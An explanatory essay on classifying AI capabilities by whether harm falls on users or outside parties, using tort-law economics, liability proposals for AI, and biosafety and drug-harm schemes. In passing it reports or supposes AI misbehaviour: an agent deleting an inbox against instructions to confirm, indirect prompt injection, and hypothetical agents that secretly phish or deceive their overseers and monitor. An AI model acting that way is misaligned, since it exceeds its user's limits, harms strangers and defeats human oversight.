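# Classifying AI capabilities by whether harms fall on the user or on outside parties

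## What does it mean to sort AI capabilities by who is harmed?

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as writing software, explaining a chemical reaction or operating a web browser. Developers and governments usually sort dangerous capabilities by subject, such as biology, cyber attack and persuasion. They could instead sort them by victim, separating capabilities that mainly endanger the user from those that endanger people who have nothing to do with the model. Tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for an injury, has long treated those two situations differently.

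One person might ask a chatbot how to starve themselves without anyone noticing, while another asks it for help injuring a neighbour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, puts both kinds of request in one class of risk, "harmful instructions", because the model would do damage simply by obeying. That grouping makes sense for writing rules about refusals, but less sense for deciding how much the user's own wishes should count. Adults have some claim to take risks with their own bodies, though a weak one when illness drives the request, and no claim to take risks with a neighbour's. The question is whether that difference is important enough to organise a whole classification of AI capabilities.

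### Users and outside parties

A user is the person or organisation that directs an AI system and receives its output. The developer trains the model and makes it available, and the deployer puts it into a product or service. An outside party is anyone who is harmed by the system without having used it or agreed to its use. Lawyers also call such a person a third party, bystander or stranger.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates most of these roles with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the developer because it trained the underlying model. It also runs the infrastructure, so it shares the deployer's role with the app company that builds the interface and writes the assistant's standing instructions. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. The paper's "third parties" are the people and services the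 agent deals with. The class of outside parties is wider, because a system can also hurt someone it never dealt with. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, separates four kinds of exposure: a person may interact with an AI system, be its subject, suffer because of it, or be excluded from it. Only the person who interacts with the system is likely to be its user; an actor whose voice a stranger has cloned, for example, may never have opened the software.

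The main difficulty in sorting capabilities this way is that sources use "user" differently. OpenAI sometimes uses it as shorthand for "user or developer", and a "developer" in its Model Spec is a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, in other words a deployer. The European Union's AI Act does not include "user" in its list of definitions, *Article 3*. It defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, counts a bank that assesses loan applications with AI among the "end users", although the same bank is a deployer under the Act.

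Whether someone is a user or an outside party depends on the particular use of a particular system. Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website. The customer who types the questions and reads the answers is the user, so bad advice from the chatbot harms a user. Now suppose one of the retailer's employees runs an AI agent to tidy the order database. The employee gives the instructions, but on the firm's behalf and with the firm's accounts, so it makes sense to treat the firm and the employee together as the user. If the agent wipes the firm's sales records, it harms the user. If it cancels a customer's order, it harms an outside party, even if that customer was using the chatbot an hour earlier.

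A medical example from Shavit and colleagues is harder to classify. An AI diagnostic tool makes a mistake. In a hospital the user is the doctor, while in a consumer app marketed as a personal diagnostic tool the user is the patient. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more responsibility may fall on the doctor in the hospital and more on the app's maker in the consumer case. This makes sorting by victim awkward, because the same error can injure a patient in the same way but fall into a different class depending on who used the tool. A hospital patient who agreed to the doctor's use of the tool fits neither class, because that patient is neither a user nor a stranger to the arrangement.

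Existing texts seldom distinguish carefully between harm to users and harm to outside parties. *Recital 13* of the AI Act says that the use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer", a group that includes customers who use a retailer's chatbot as well as people who never use it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as damage to "third-parties", which, taken literally, excludes harm to users.

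### Whose systems the AI acts on

Discussions of AI and outside parties tend to confuse who bears the harm with whose systems the AI acts on. A self-contained capability directly affects only the user's own conversation, files or accounts. An outward-acting capability directly changes systems, accounts or property belonging to others. Either kind of capability can harm users or outside parties.

| | The AI acts only within the user's own affairs | The AI acts on other people's systems |
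|---|---|---|
| **The harm falls on the user** | An email agent deletes its owner's inbox | A shopping agent buys its user an expensive flight the user never wanted |
| **The harm falls on outside parties** | A chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the user releases it | An agent breaks into a company's network and steals its customers' records |

The inbox case is a real incident reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). OpenClaw, an AI assistant, began mass-deleting the email of its user, Meta's director of AI safety, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

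In a hypothetical from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The agent has changed a record in the airline's booking system, but the loss falls on the user, not the airline.

The pathogen cell matters most for the argument. A model that answers a question in text doesn't change anyone's systems, yet it could put more people at risk than the other three cells combined. The word "direct" in the definition of a self-contained capability allows for this, because the user carries out the remaining steps. OpenAI forbids its models to give steps for making, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule has OpenAI's highest level of authority, so no customer or user can override it. Images can work the same way on a smaller scale.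 Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI and security policy, notes that models can already produce realistic explicit pictures of people who never consented. Making such a picture requires no access to the victim's accounts.

Moving along the bottom row changes whether the AI or a person carries out the harmful act. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts an agent that could carry out a cyber intrusion on its own with a chatbot that advises a human hacker. The company under attack may lose the same data either way. With the chatbot, though, a person still has to break in, and they may lack the skill, lose their nerve or be caught by the police first.

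Real tasks often affect both the user and outside parties. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a request to clean up an inbox by deleting old promotional mail and unsubscribing from newsletters. Deleting mail changes only the user's account, but unsubscribing changes the sender's mailing list. The Model Spec's single instruction for both is to favour whatever is least disruptive "to the user, as well as non-users".

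### Capabilities, uses and accidents

A capability harms no one until somebody uses it, so sorting capabilities by who is harmed means sorting them by a forecast of how they will be used. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wants the model to answer, but to refuse anyone who asks how to get away with shoplifting, even though both answers would contain much the same knowledge. It concedes that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer, and treats that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine around it, and conclude that safety is not an inherent property of an AI model.

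Measurement raises the same difficulty. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns that a model's performance varies substantially with its tools, the time it has and the user's expertise. The guide also tells evaluators to ask whether a capability that helps an attacker would strengthen the defence as well. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. This is a serious problem for any scheme that must assign each capability to one of two categories.

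Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. Either can harm users or outside parties, though the standard examples are accidents that harm users, such as a deleted inbox, and misuse that harms strangers, such as a bioweapon. An agent can injure a bystander even when its user means no harm. Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island state senator, had this case in mind when she presented a bill about AI that "does something harmful that the user never intended", according to What's Up Newp. Outsiders can also deliberately harm the user. Curl and Rozenshtein describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. Such attacks have let outsiders take over a person's chatbot session and steal the conversation history. Shavit and colleagues call this a "vulnerability",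 and distinguish it from "failure", where an agent does its task badly, and "abuse", where somebody uses an agent for harmful ends.

Lawyers sometimes use "misuse" more broadly. The European Commission describes the AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It doesn't require bad intent, so asking a homework helper about the dose of a medicine could qualify.

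### Sorting by subject and by kind of harm

The main alternative to sorting by victim is the domain list, a list of risk subjects that an organisation uses to decide what to test and restrict. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists five: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The British government's AI Security Institute groups test results similarly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with sections on cyber, autonomy, and chemistry and biology. The large developers also keep their own lists.

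Sorting AI capabilities by domain is practical because testing needs specialists, and a virologist cannot grade a hacking attempt. But a domain heading may not show who is harmed. "Persuasion and manipulation" could cover both a chatbot that manipulates its own user and a model that writes propaganda for its user to aim at other people.

Curl and Rozenshtein sort by kind of harm instead, in six categories:

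- misinformation and disinformation
- bias in automated decisions
- privacy and surveillance
- economic harm and inequality from automation
- security threats
- psychological harm

The categories leave out environmental damage and copyright disputes, and they overlap. For example, algorithmic pricing, where a company charges different customers different prices for the same thing, can invade privacy, cost people money and discriminate by race at once.

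The kind of harm often predicts who is harmed. Psychological harm falls mostly on users, as in the lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Biased decisions fall mostly on outside parties: when a judge consults COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk for use in sentencing, the defendant neither runs the program nor chooses it. Deepfakes and job losses also mainly harm people other than the user. Privacy harms can fall on either group. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, scraped billions of photographs from the web without the subjects' consent, whereas people who confide in a chatbot disclose intimate details themselves. Security harms can also fall on either group, since a phishing email harms its recipient while a prompt injection can be used to steal from the user. A regulator using these six categories would still have to ask who is harmed in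 at least two of them, privacy and security.

### Costs outside the bargain

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of pre-trial risk scores. Bias in such a tool is more likely to harm the accused than the people who buy it, so the buyers have less reason to demand a better one. The paper extends the point to future generations, who cannot penalise a company today, and predicts that AI companies will spend too little on preventing such harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the term more narrowly. It reserves "negative externality" for indirect harms, such as those from the resources needed to run AI systems, and classifies anything that results from a model's output as "direct" harm.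 Under that definition, an AI-written email that defrauds a stranger does direct harm, though an economist would call the stranger's loss an externality.

### What a classification is for

Developers and governments classify capabilities to decide what to test, who gets access and who pays for damage. A scheme that suits one of these decisions may work badly for another. Grouping capabilities by subject works well enough for organising tests.

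Decisions about access, however, depend on who could be harmed. A warning and a signature may be enough to let an adult risk their own savings, but a user can't consent on a stranger's behalf. The table's columns matter here as well as its rows. A deployer can make an agent ask for approval before it spends money or changes someone else's records, which gives a person a chance to stop it, but the last chance to stop dangerous advice is before the model answers.

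The Rhode Island General Assembly has already considered writing the distinction into liability law. *H 5224* (2025) would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been, for certain injuries to a "non-user". It applied where neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended the system's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill defined neither "user" nor "non-user", so a court would have had to decide which the hospital patient was. The following year's version, *H 8052* (2026), drops "non-user" altogether. Liability under it depends on whether the user, or a firm that modified the system, intended the harmful conduct or caused it through negligence, and an injured user could apparently claim too. On March 26, 2026, a committee recommended holding that bill for further study, according to the legislation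 tracker BillTrack50.

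## Why does tort theory treat harm to strangers differently from harm to customers?

Rhode Island's 2025 bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to "non-users", but not for injuries to users. The economics of tort law offers a reason for this distinction. A pizza parlour that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, but if one of its delivery vans hits a pedestrian, most customers will keep buying its pizza. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use this example to argue that the case for making firms pay is stronger when the victims are strangers than when they are customers.

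They also point to the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon took in $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill and $23.6 billion in the next. Two quarters of revenue don't prove much, because Exxon might have earned even more without the spill. Still, the spill gave motorists little selfish reason to switch brands, whereas petrol that ruined their engines would have given them one.

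Liability also affects prices. Even a careful pizza parlour will cause some accidents. Customers who know that the food occasionally makes people ill will allow for that when they decide how much pizza to buy. They won't allow for the pedestrians hit by the parlour's delivery vans, because those accidents don't harm the customers. If the parlour has to compensate the pedestrians, it will raise its prices, and people will buy less pizza from firms with dangerous vans.

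Most of Polinsky and Shavell's article argues against product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries to their own customers. For widely sold products such as cars and medicines, they think customers and regulators already put plenty of pressure on manufacturers, and they report that studies of several such products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. Legal expenses also exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Lawsuits by strangers are expensive too, so the argument shows only that liability to strangers is easier to justify than liability to customers, and it may still cost more than it is worth.

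Most judges and commentators view product liability more favorably than Polinsky and Shavell do, as their article acknowledges, and Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) published a response to it. Polinsky and Shavell also leave fairness out of their calculation. Anyone who thinks a careless company owes its victims compensation as a matter of fairness has less reason to care whether they were customers.

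### A simple model

A simple model makes the difference clearer. It is a simplification, and ignores insurance, legal fees and any wish on the company's part to avoid hurting people. Suppose that a company spends *x* on care, and that a harm of size *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society pays for both the care and the harm, so it is best off when this total is as small as possible:

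*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Now suppose that no law makes the company pay for the harm. It still loses money if buyers notice the risk and insist on a lower price. Let *k* be the share of the risk that buyers notice and charge for in this way. The company will then minimise a different total:

*x* + *k* × *p*(*x*)*h*

If the victims are customers who understand the risk perfectly, *k* is 1 and the company's interests match society's, but if they are strangers, *k* is 0 and the company spends nothing on care.

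Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss falls by $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000, so society comes out $3,000 ahead. But the company saves only *k* times $8,000, so it will buy the safeguard only if *k* is above 0.625 ($5,000 / $8,000).

| Share of the risk that buyers charge for (*k*) | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | Company's expected cost with the safeguard | Does the company buy it? |
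|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strangers) | $0 | $5,000 | No |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $6,000 | No |
| 0.8 | $8,000 | $6,600 | Yes |
| 1 (fully informed customers) | $10,000 | $7,000 | Yes |

A company needs less pressure from buyers to adopt a cheaper safeguard. If the safeguard cost $1,000 and worked just as well, the company would buy it at any *k* above 0.125. So when buyers are only dimly aware of a risk, companies will still adopt safeguards that cost far less than the harm they prevent, but will skip those that cost only slightly less. When all the victims are strangers, companies in the model skip both kinds.

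That is probably too bleak. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, but describes this as a kind of worst case, because the people who run AI companies and work for them do care whom their products hurt. Injuries to outsiders may also bring a company bad publicity, though we would have to check the incident records to see how much.

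Many defects endanger both customers and strangers. The same paper cites Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers who demand good brakes for their own safety also protect pedestrians. If half of the expected harm falls on well-informed customers and half on strangers, *k* is 0.5. Similarly, an AI agent that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to delete its user's email or cancel a stranger's order.

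Misuse is different because the buyer may want the feature that causes the harm. A fraudster would pay more for a model without safeguards, so for that buyer *k* is below zero. Microsoft has asked for regulation of facial recognition on related grounds. Without regulation or liability, safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than they bring in, even if it would prefer to build them.

### What users know about the risk

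The value of *k* depends on what buyers know. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) worked out how buyers' knowledge affects outcomes under three rules: no liability, negligence (the seller pays only if it failed to take reasonable care) and strict liability. He calls an outcome efficient if it maximizes total benefit minus the costs of accidents and of preventing them. The table compares his results for customers with his result for strangers when only the seller can make an accident less likely.

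| Who is at risk | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who know each seller's risk | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Customers who know only the average risk | Inefficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Customers who misjudge the average risk | Inefficient | Inefficient | Efficient |
| Strangers | Inefficient | Inefficient | Efficient |

Customers who misjudge the risk get the same results as strangers. Even customers who know the average risk can do little to make sellers careful. Suppose diners know how often restaurants cause food poisoning but can't tell clean kitchens from dirty ones. A restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it doesn't spend the money. For care, *k* is therefore 0, even though the diners are right about the average risk.

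Shavell concludes that courts should not let such a restaurant argue that its customers accepted the risk. An AI company could make the same argument about users who clicked "I agree" to its terms. The argument is weak if users know that chatbots make mistakes but don't know which chatbot makes the fewest.

Most AI users are probably in roughly the diners' position. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares them to consumers of aviation software, who can't judge its safety, and adds that the decisions of neural networks are hard to explain. But people find out about some harms faster than others. When an agent deletes someone's inbox, the owner knows at once which product did it and can tell others. A person who follows slightly wrong medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. Polinsky and Shavell argue that problems with widely sold products commonly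 attract the attention of consumers and regulators, which suggests a higher *k* for a famous chatbot than for an obscure app built on the same model.

Users and outside parties therefore differ in degree. Outside parties are at or near 0, while users could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. This helps classify the hospital patient, who seemed to be neither a user nor a stranger. An economist would ask whether anyone would lose business if the hospital used a worse diagnostic tool. Patients who don't know which software their doctor uses can't choose a hospital by it, so they need the same protection as strangers, even if they signed a consent form. Employees whose employer picks the software may be no better off, although in Shavell's model workers who understand the dangers of a job can hold out for higher wages.

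In Shavell's model, strict liability works for misinformed customers because they expect full compensation, so it doesn't matter whether they judged the risk correctly. He points out that this fails for losses that money can't compensate for, such as death. Someone who underestimates a deadly risk will still take too much of it.

### Careful companies can still do too much

Strangers face another problem even when every company is careful, because some accidents happen anyway. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing under a negligence rule, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding whether to drive. Each trip adds a little to the danger for pedestrians, and he makes too many trips. Taxi fares also leave out pedestrians' losses, so rides are too cheap and people take too many of them. Restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning don't have this problem, because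 they bear the remaining risk themselves and eat out less.

Suppose the earlier numbers describe a single deployment of an AI system, and the company has bought the safeguard and still expects to make $1,500 after all its costs. Outsiders face an expected loss of $2,000, so society would be $500 better off without the deployment. Under negligence, the company goes ahead because it has taken reasonable care and will owe nothing. Under strict liability, it cancels because it would expect to pay $2,000 in damages.

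Courts could in theory ask whether the activity was worthwhile, but Shavell doubts that they could do it well, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar point about cars and applies it to AI in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He writes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether AI developers followed well-established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

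The same reasoning applies to anything else that courts leave out of "reasonable care". Shavell's example is research into safety technology. If courts never find a firm negligent for doing too little research, the firm will do too little. This may matter more for AI than for cars, because many of the safeguards that AI developers need don't exist yet.

The analysis so far assumed that only the company could prevent the accident. When the victim can help too, as is often the case, strict liability has a drawback of its own, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid danger. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and care can get both sides to do the right amount of a risky activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do that. In his example, if a power mower's manufacturer pays for every injury to a careful owner,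 the owner has no reason to mow less often.

One reason to treat users and outside parties differently that doesn't depend on prices is that the owner of an AI agent decides how often to run it and which accounts it can access, while a stranger whose data it leaks usually had no say in either. Shavell explains the areas where the law already imposes strict liability in a similar way. Keeping wild animals is unusual and dangerous, while the people they might bite are just going about their lives, so it makes sense to place liability on the owner.

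Shavell also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that courts judge reasonable care correctly. Real lawsuits are slow and expensive, so strict liability will do less good than the table suggests.

### When the person responsible can't pay

Liability has little effect on people who have no money. Lawyers call them judgment-proof because they couldn't pay the damages a court would award. If the company deciding whether to buy the $5,000 safeguard is strictly liable but owns only $300,000, it can never lose more than that. The safeguard then saves it 0.8% of $300,000, or $2,400, so the company won't buy it. It would need more than $625,000 for the safeguard to be worth buying. Being poor has the same effect on the company's decision as a low *k*.

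Most misuse of AI starts with a user, and few users could compensate the victims of a serious attack. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study harm that customers do to others when using a product. Guns are a leading example. They find that if customers can pay for the harm they do, the law should hold only the customers liable. Someone who expects to pay for accidents will think harder about whether to own a gun, look for one with a good lock and store it carefully. Manufacturers will then make safer guns because their customers want them. In the simple model, making the customer liable raises *k* to 1, even though the victims are strangers.

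Customers with little to lose in a lawsuit want cheap guns and won't pay for locks. Hay and Spier suggest "residual-manufacturer liability" for the harm these customers cause: the customer pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. Manufacturers then have a reason to design safer guns, and the price of guns rises to cover the harm. Customers still take too little care, but this is the best result strict liability can achieve if customers are all alike.

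If customers differ, the rule can backfire. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 potential customers, 99 are harmless and would pay up to $12.99 for it. The other does $300 of harm and would pay up to $310.01. None of them could pay damages. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10, everyone buys, and society gains about $296 after subtracting the harm. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to cover an average of $3 of harm per customer, so it charges $13. That is one cent more than the harmless customers will pay, so they leave. The price then rises to $310, only the dangerous customer buys, and society's gain falls to one cent.

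Hay and Spier's figures are illustrative, but AI companies do have many harmless users and a few dangerous ones. The problem depends on the manufacturer being unable to tell them apart. A gun maker usually doesn't know what happens to a gun after the sale, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also limit its most dangerous capabilities to customers it has checked. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful models in this way. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, is much more like the gun maker.

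Differences in wealth among customers cause a separate problem. Customers who can pay for their own accidents don't want to pay a price that also covers everyone else's. Hay and Spier show that manufacturers may offer them a version with so many safety features that customers without money wouldn't want to buy it. The customers who do buy it then get more safety than is worth having.

Hay and Spier leave open how far along the supply chain liability should go. Timothy McVeigh destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City with a bomb that he made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and put in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser manufacturer, the fuel company and the truck company should all have been responsible for the 168 deaths. The same question arises for a developer whose model gives a bomber instructions for mixing the ingredients.

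### Weil's proposal for AI

Weil applies the distinction between customers and strangers to AI policy. He argues that users who get hurt can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, while third parties have no such leverage. He would therefore hold developers strictly liable for many of the harms their systems do to outsiders.

Weil's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. Under negligence law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one. Weil thinks the developer should pay when the user is innocent. He helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines.

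Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Courts generally apply strict liability to a dangerous activity only if it is also uncommon. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks this restriction is wrong because it exempts common dangers such as hunting, construction and gas pipelines. The restriction would be hard to apply to AI, since only a handful of companies develop frontier models but huge numbers of people use them.

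Strict liability still fails if the harm is more than the developer can pay for. A company worth $100 billion that risks a $1 trillion catastrophe has at most a tenth of the loss at stake. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) when an accident could easily have been much worse.

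In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't find enough willing participants. It tricks and coerces people into joining, and deceives its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

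The punitive damages here are 200 times the actual harm. Weil admits that courts resist such large multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure the 0.2% risk precisely enough. If the true figure were 0.02%, the punitive damages should be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risk with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong. That is fair, but a jury needs a specific figure to set damages, while a regulator can require a test based on a rough range.

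The scheme also works only if near misses happen. Weil concedes that the threat of punitive damages won't worry developers who expect no smaller accidents before a catastrophe. In an online discussion, he also accepted that companies might work hard to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk.

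Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would involve a cautious insurer and make developers pay for risk as soon as they deployed a system. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy. A Harvard College (2026) notice for Weil's February 2026 talk lists insurance alongside strict liability and punitive damages, so his proposal still has all three parts.

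Even this would not cover some harms to outsiders. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which pushes OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for what OpenAI did. Weil also thinks that tort law can't deal with political disinformation, and that it would be hard to enforce against companies abroad unless countries agreed to enforce each other's judgments.

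### Ramakrishnan's objection, and the replies

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, would rely mainly on negligence and thinks no kind of liability is enough. He has two main worries about Weil's approach.

One is that outsiders gain from AI as well as lose. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders protect millions of people who have never used the model. Under strict liability, the developer pays for strangers' losses but isn't rewarded for their gains. In the earlier example, the company made $1,500 and exposed outsiders to an expected loss of $2,000. If the same deployment also brought outsiders $1,000 of benefits, society would gain $500 from it, but under strict liability the company would expect to lose $500 and so wouldn't deploy. Ramakrishnan thinks that under negligence, a court can consider such benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

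Weil had already answered a similar argument from an earlier article that Ramakrishnan co-wrote. If AI benefits the public, he says, the government should subsidise those benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on other people as a hidden subsidy. Developers may also be able to cut the risk without losing much of the benefit, and strict liability gives them a reason to try. This is a good answer if the government can target subsidies well, but a defensive security tool's benefit to strangers may be as hard to estimate as the damage it could do.

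Ramakrishnan also worries that society depends on AI developers to discover what their own systems can do, while the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look too closely or to publish what they find. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and doesn't think any change in liability rules would adequately deal with the problem.

This could happen under negligence because an internal report describing a danger gives a victim's lawyer evidence that the company knew about it and carried on. Under strict liability, the company pays whether it knew or not, so the report is less damaging. But victims still have to prove that the AI system caused their injury, and the company's own tests could help them do so. Weil's punitive damages might make the problem worse, since the obvious evidence for a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would be the developer's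 own estimate.

Weil argues that strict liability encourages safety research, because a developer that finds a way to prevent accidents will pay less in damages. He and Ramakrishnan could both be right, since a developer would have good reason to look for problems it can fix cheaply but also to avoid writing down the ones it can't. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer will want to see test results before covering a system.

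Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with the government or credibly neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Weil doubts that regulators can write good rules for a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe. That is a serious objection to detailed rules about how to build AI systems, but a much weaker one to requiring developers to test for dangers and report what they find. That requirement should cover dangers to users as well as to outside parties, because a developer often can't know before testing a system which group it will hurt.

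## Which schemes already sort hazards by who bears them or where they act?

Experts in laboratory safety and drug policy have tried to rate harm to the user separately from harm to other people. A virus can infect the technician who works with it and then spread through a city. Alcohol damages drinkers' livers, and drunk drivers kill pedestrians. Experts in both fields ran into problems that a similar scheme for AI would face.

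### Microbes

The third edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2004) sorts microbes into four risk groups, each with one rating for individual risk and another for community risk.

| Risk group | Individual risk | Community risk | What the microbe does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | None or low | Unlikely to cause disease |
| 2 | Moderate | Low | Can cause disease, but treatment exists and it has limited ability to spread |
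| 3 | High | Low | Usually causes serious disease, but treatment exists and it doesn't ordinarily pass from person to person |
| 4 | High | High | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily, and there is usually no effective treatment |

Most national lists put the Ebola virus in Group 4.

The table has no group for microbes that pose little risk to the individual but a high risk to the community. This makes sense for infections, because a microbe usually escapes a laboratory by infecting someone who works there, and that person suffers as much as anyone else. But a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails is in no danger from them. A version of this table for AI would need an extra row for capabilities that are harmless to the user but dangerous to other people, and most of the worry about misuse would belong in that row.

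WHO's manual also has four biosafety levels, which classify laboratories rather than microbes. They range from Level 1, where people work at an open bench, to Level 4, where they enter through an airlock, shower on the way out and send their waste for special treatment. The microbe's risk group helps to determine the level, but WHO warned against inferring the level from the group alone. Work on a Group 2 microbe generally calls for Level 2, but Level 3 may be more appropriate if the experiment will fill the air with concentrated droplets. The manual lists eleven other factors, including the infectious dose, the amount of concentrated material and the kind of work planned.

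Even a microbe's risk group can differ between countries, because the risk it poses to the community could be low in one and high in another. WHO told each country to draw up its own list, taking account of local immunity and whether vaccines and treatments were available there.

Despite the warning, people came to assume that a Group 3 microbe meant a Level 3 laboratory. In the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020), WHO moved away from fixed groups and levels and asked laboratories to assess the risk of each piece of work. That risk depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff as well as on the microbe. The old levels have not vanished completely. According to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* from ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals, the material on Levels 2 and 3 now comes under "heightened control measures"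 and the material on Level 4 under "maximum containment measures".

AI capabilities have the same problem, because the danger from a model that can find software flaws depends on who is using it and what tools it has. The label "dangerous to outside parties" could be a reasonable starting point for an assessment, but developers would be tempted to use the label instead of doing the assessment.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, on the American government's biosafety levels, which set increasingly strict precautions. It did not adopt the biosafety risk groups, which rate risk to the individual and risk to the community separately. A biosafety level is a single number, so it does not distinguish between the two.

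### Drugs

In *Drug Harms in the UK* (The Lancet, 2010), David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips gave each drug one numerical score for harm to users and another for harm to others.

At a one-day workshop, a panel of drug experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Nine kinds fall on the user, including death, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven fall on other people, including injury, crime and damage to families. For each kind of harm, the panel gave 100 points to the worst drug and scored the rest relative to it. The panel then decided how much weight each kind of harm deserved. A drug that scored 50 on a harm with a weight of 10% would get 5 points towards its total out of 100.

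Alcohol came first, heroin second and crack cocaine third. The last two columns of this table show their totals recalculated from the published scores, with less weight given to harms to other people.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total | Total if harm to others counts a third as much | Total if it counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 41 | 26 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 41 | 34 |
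| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | 43 | 37 |

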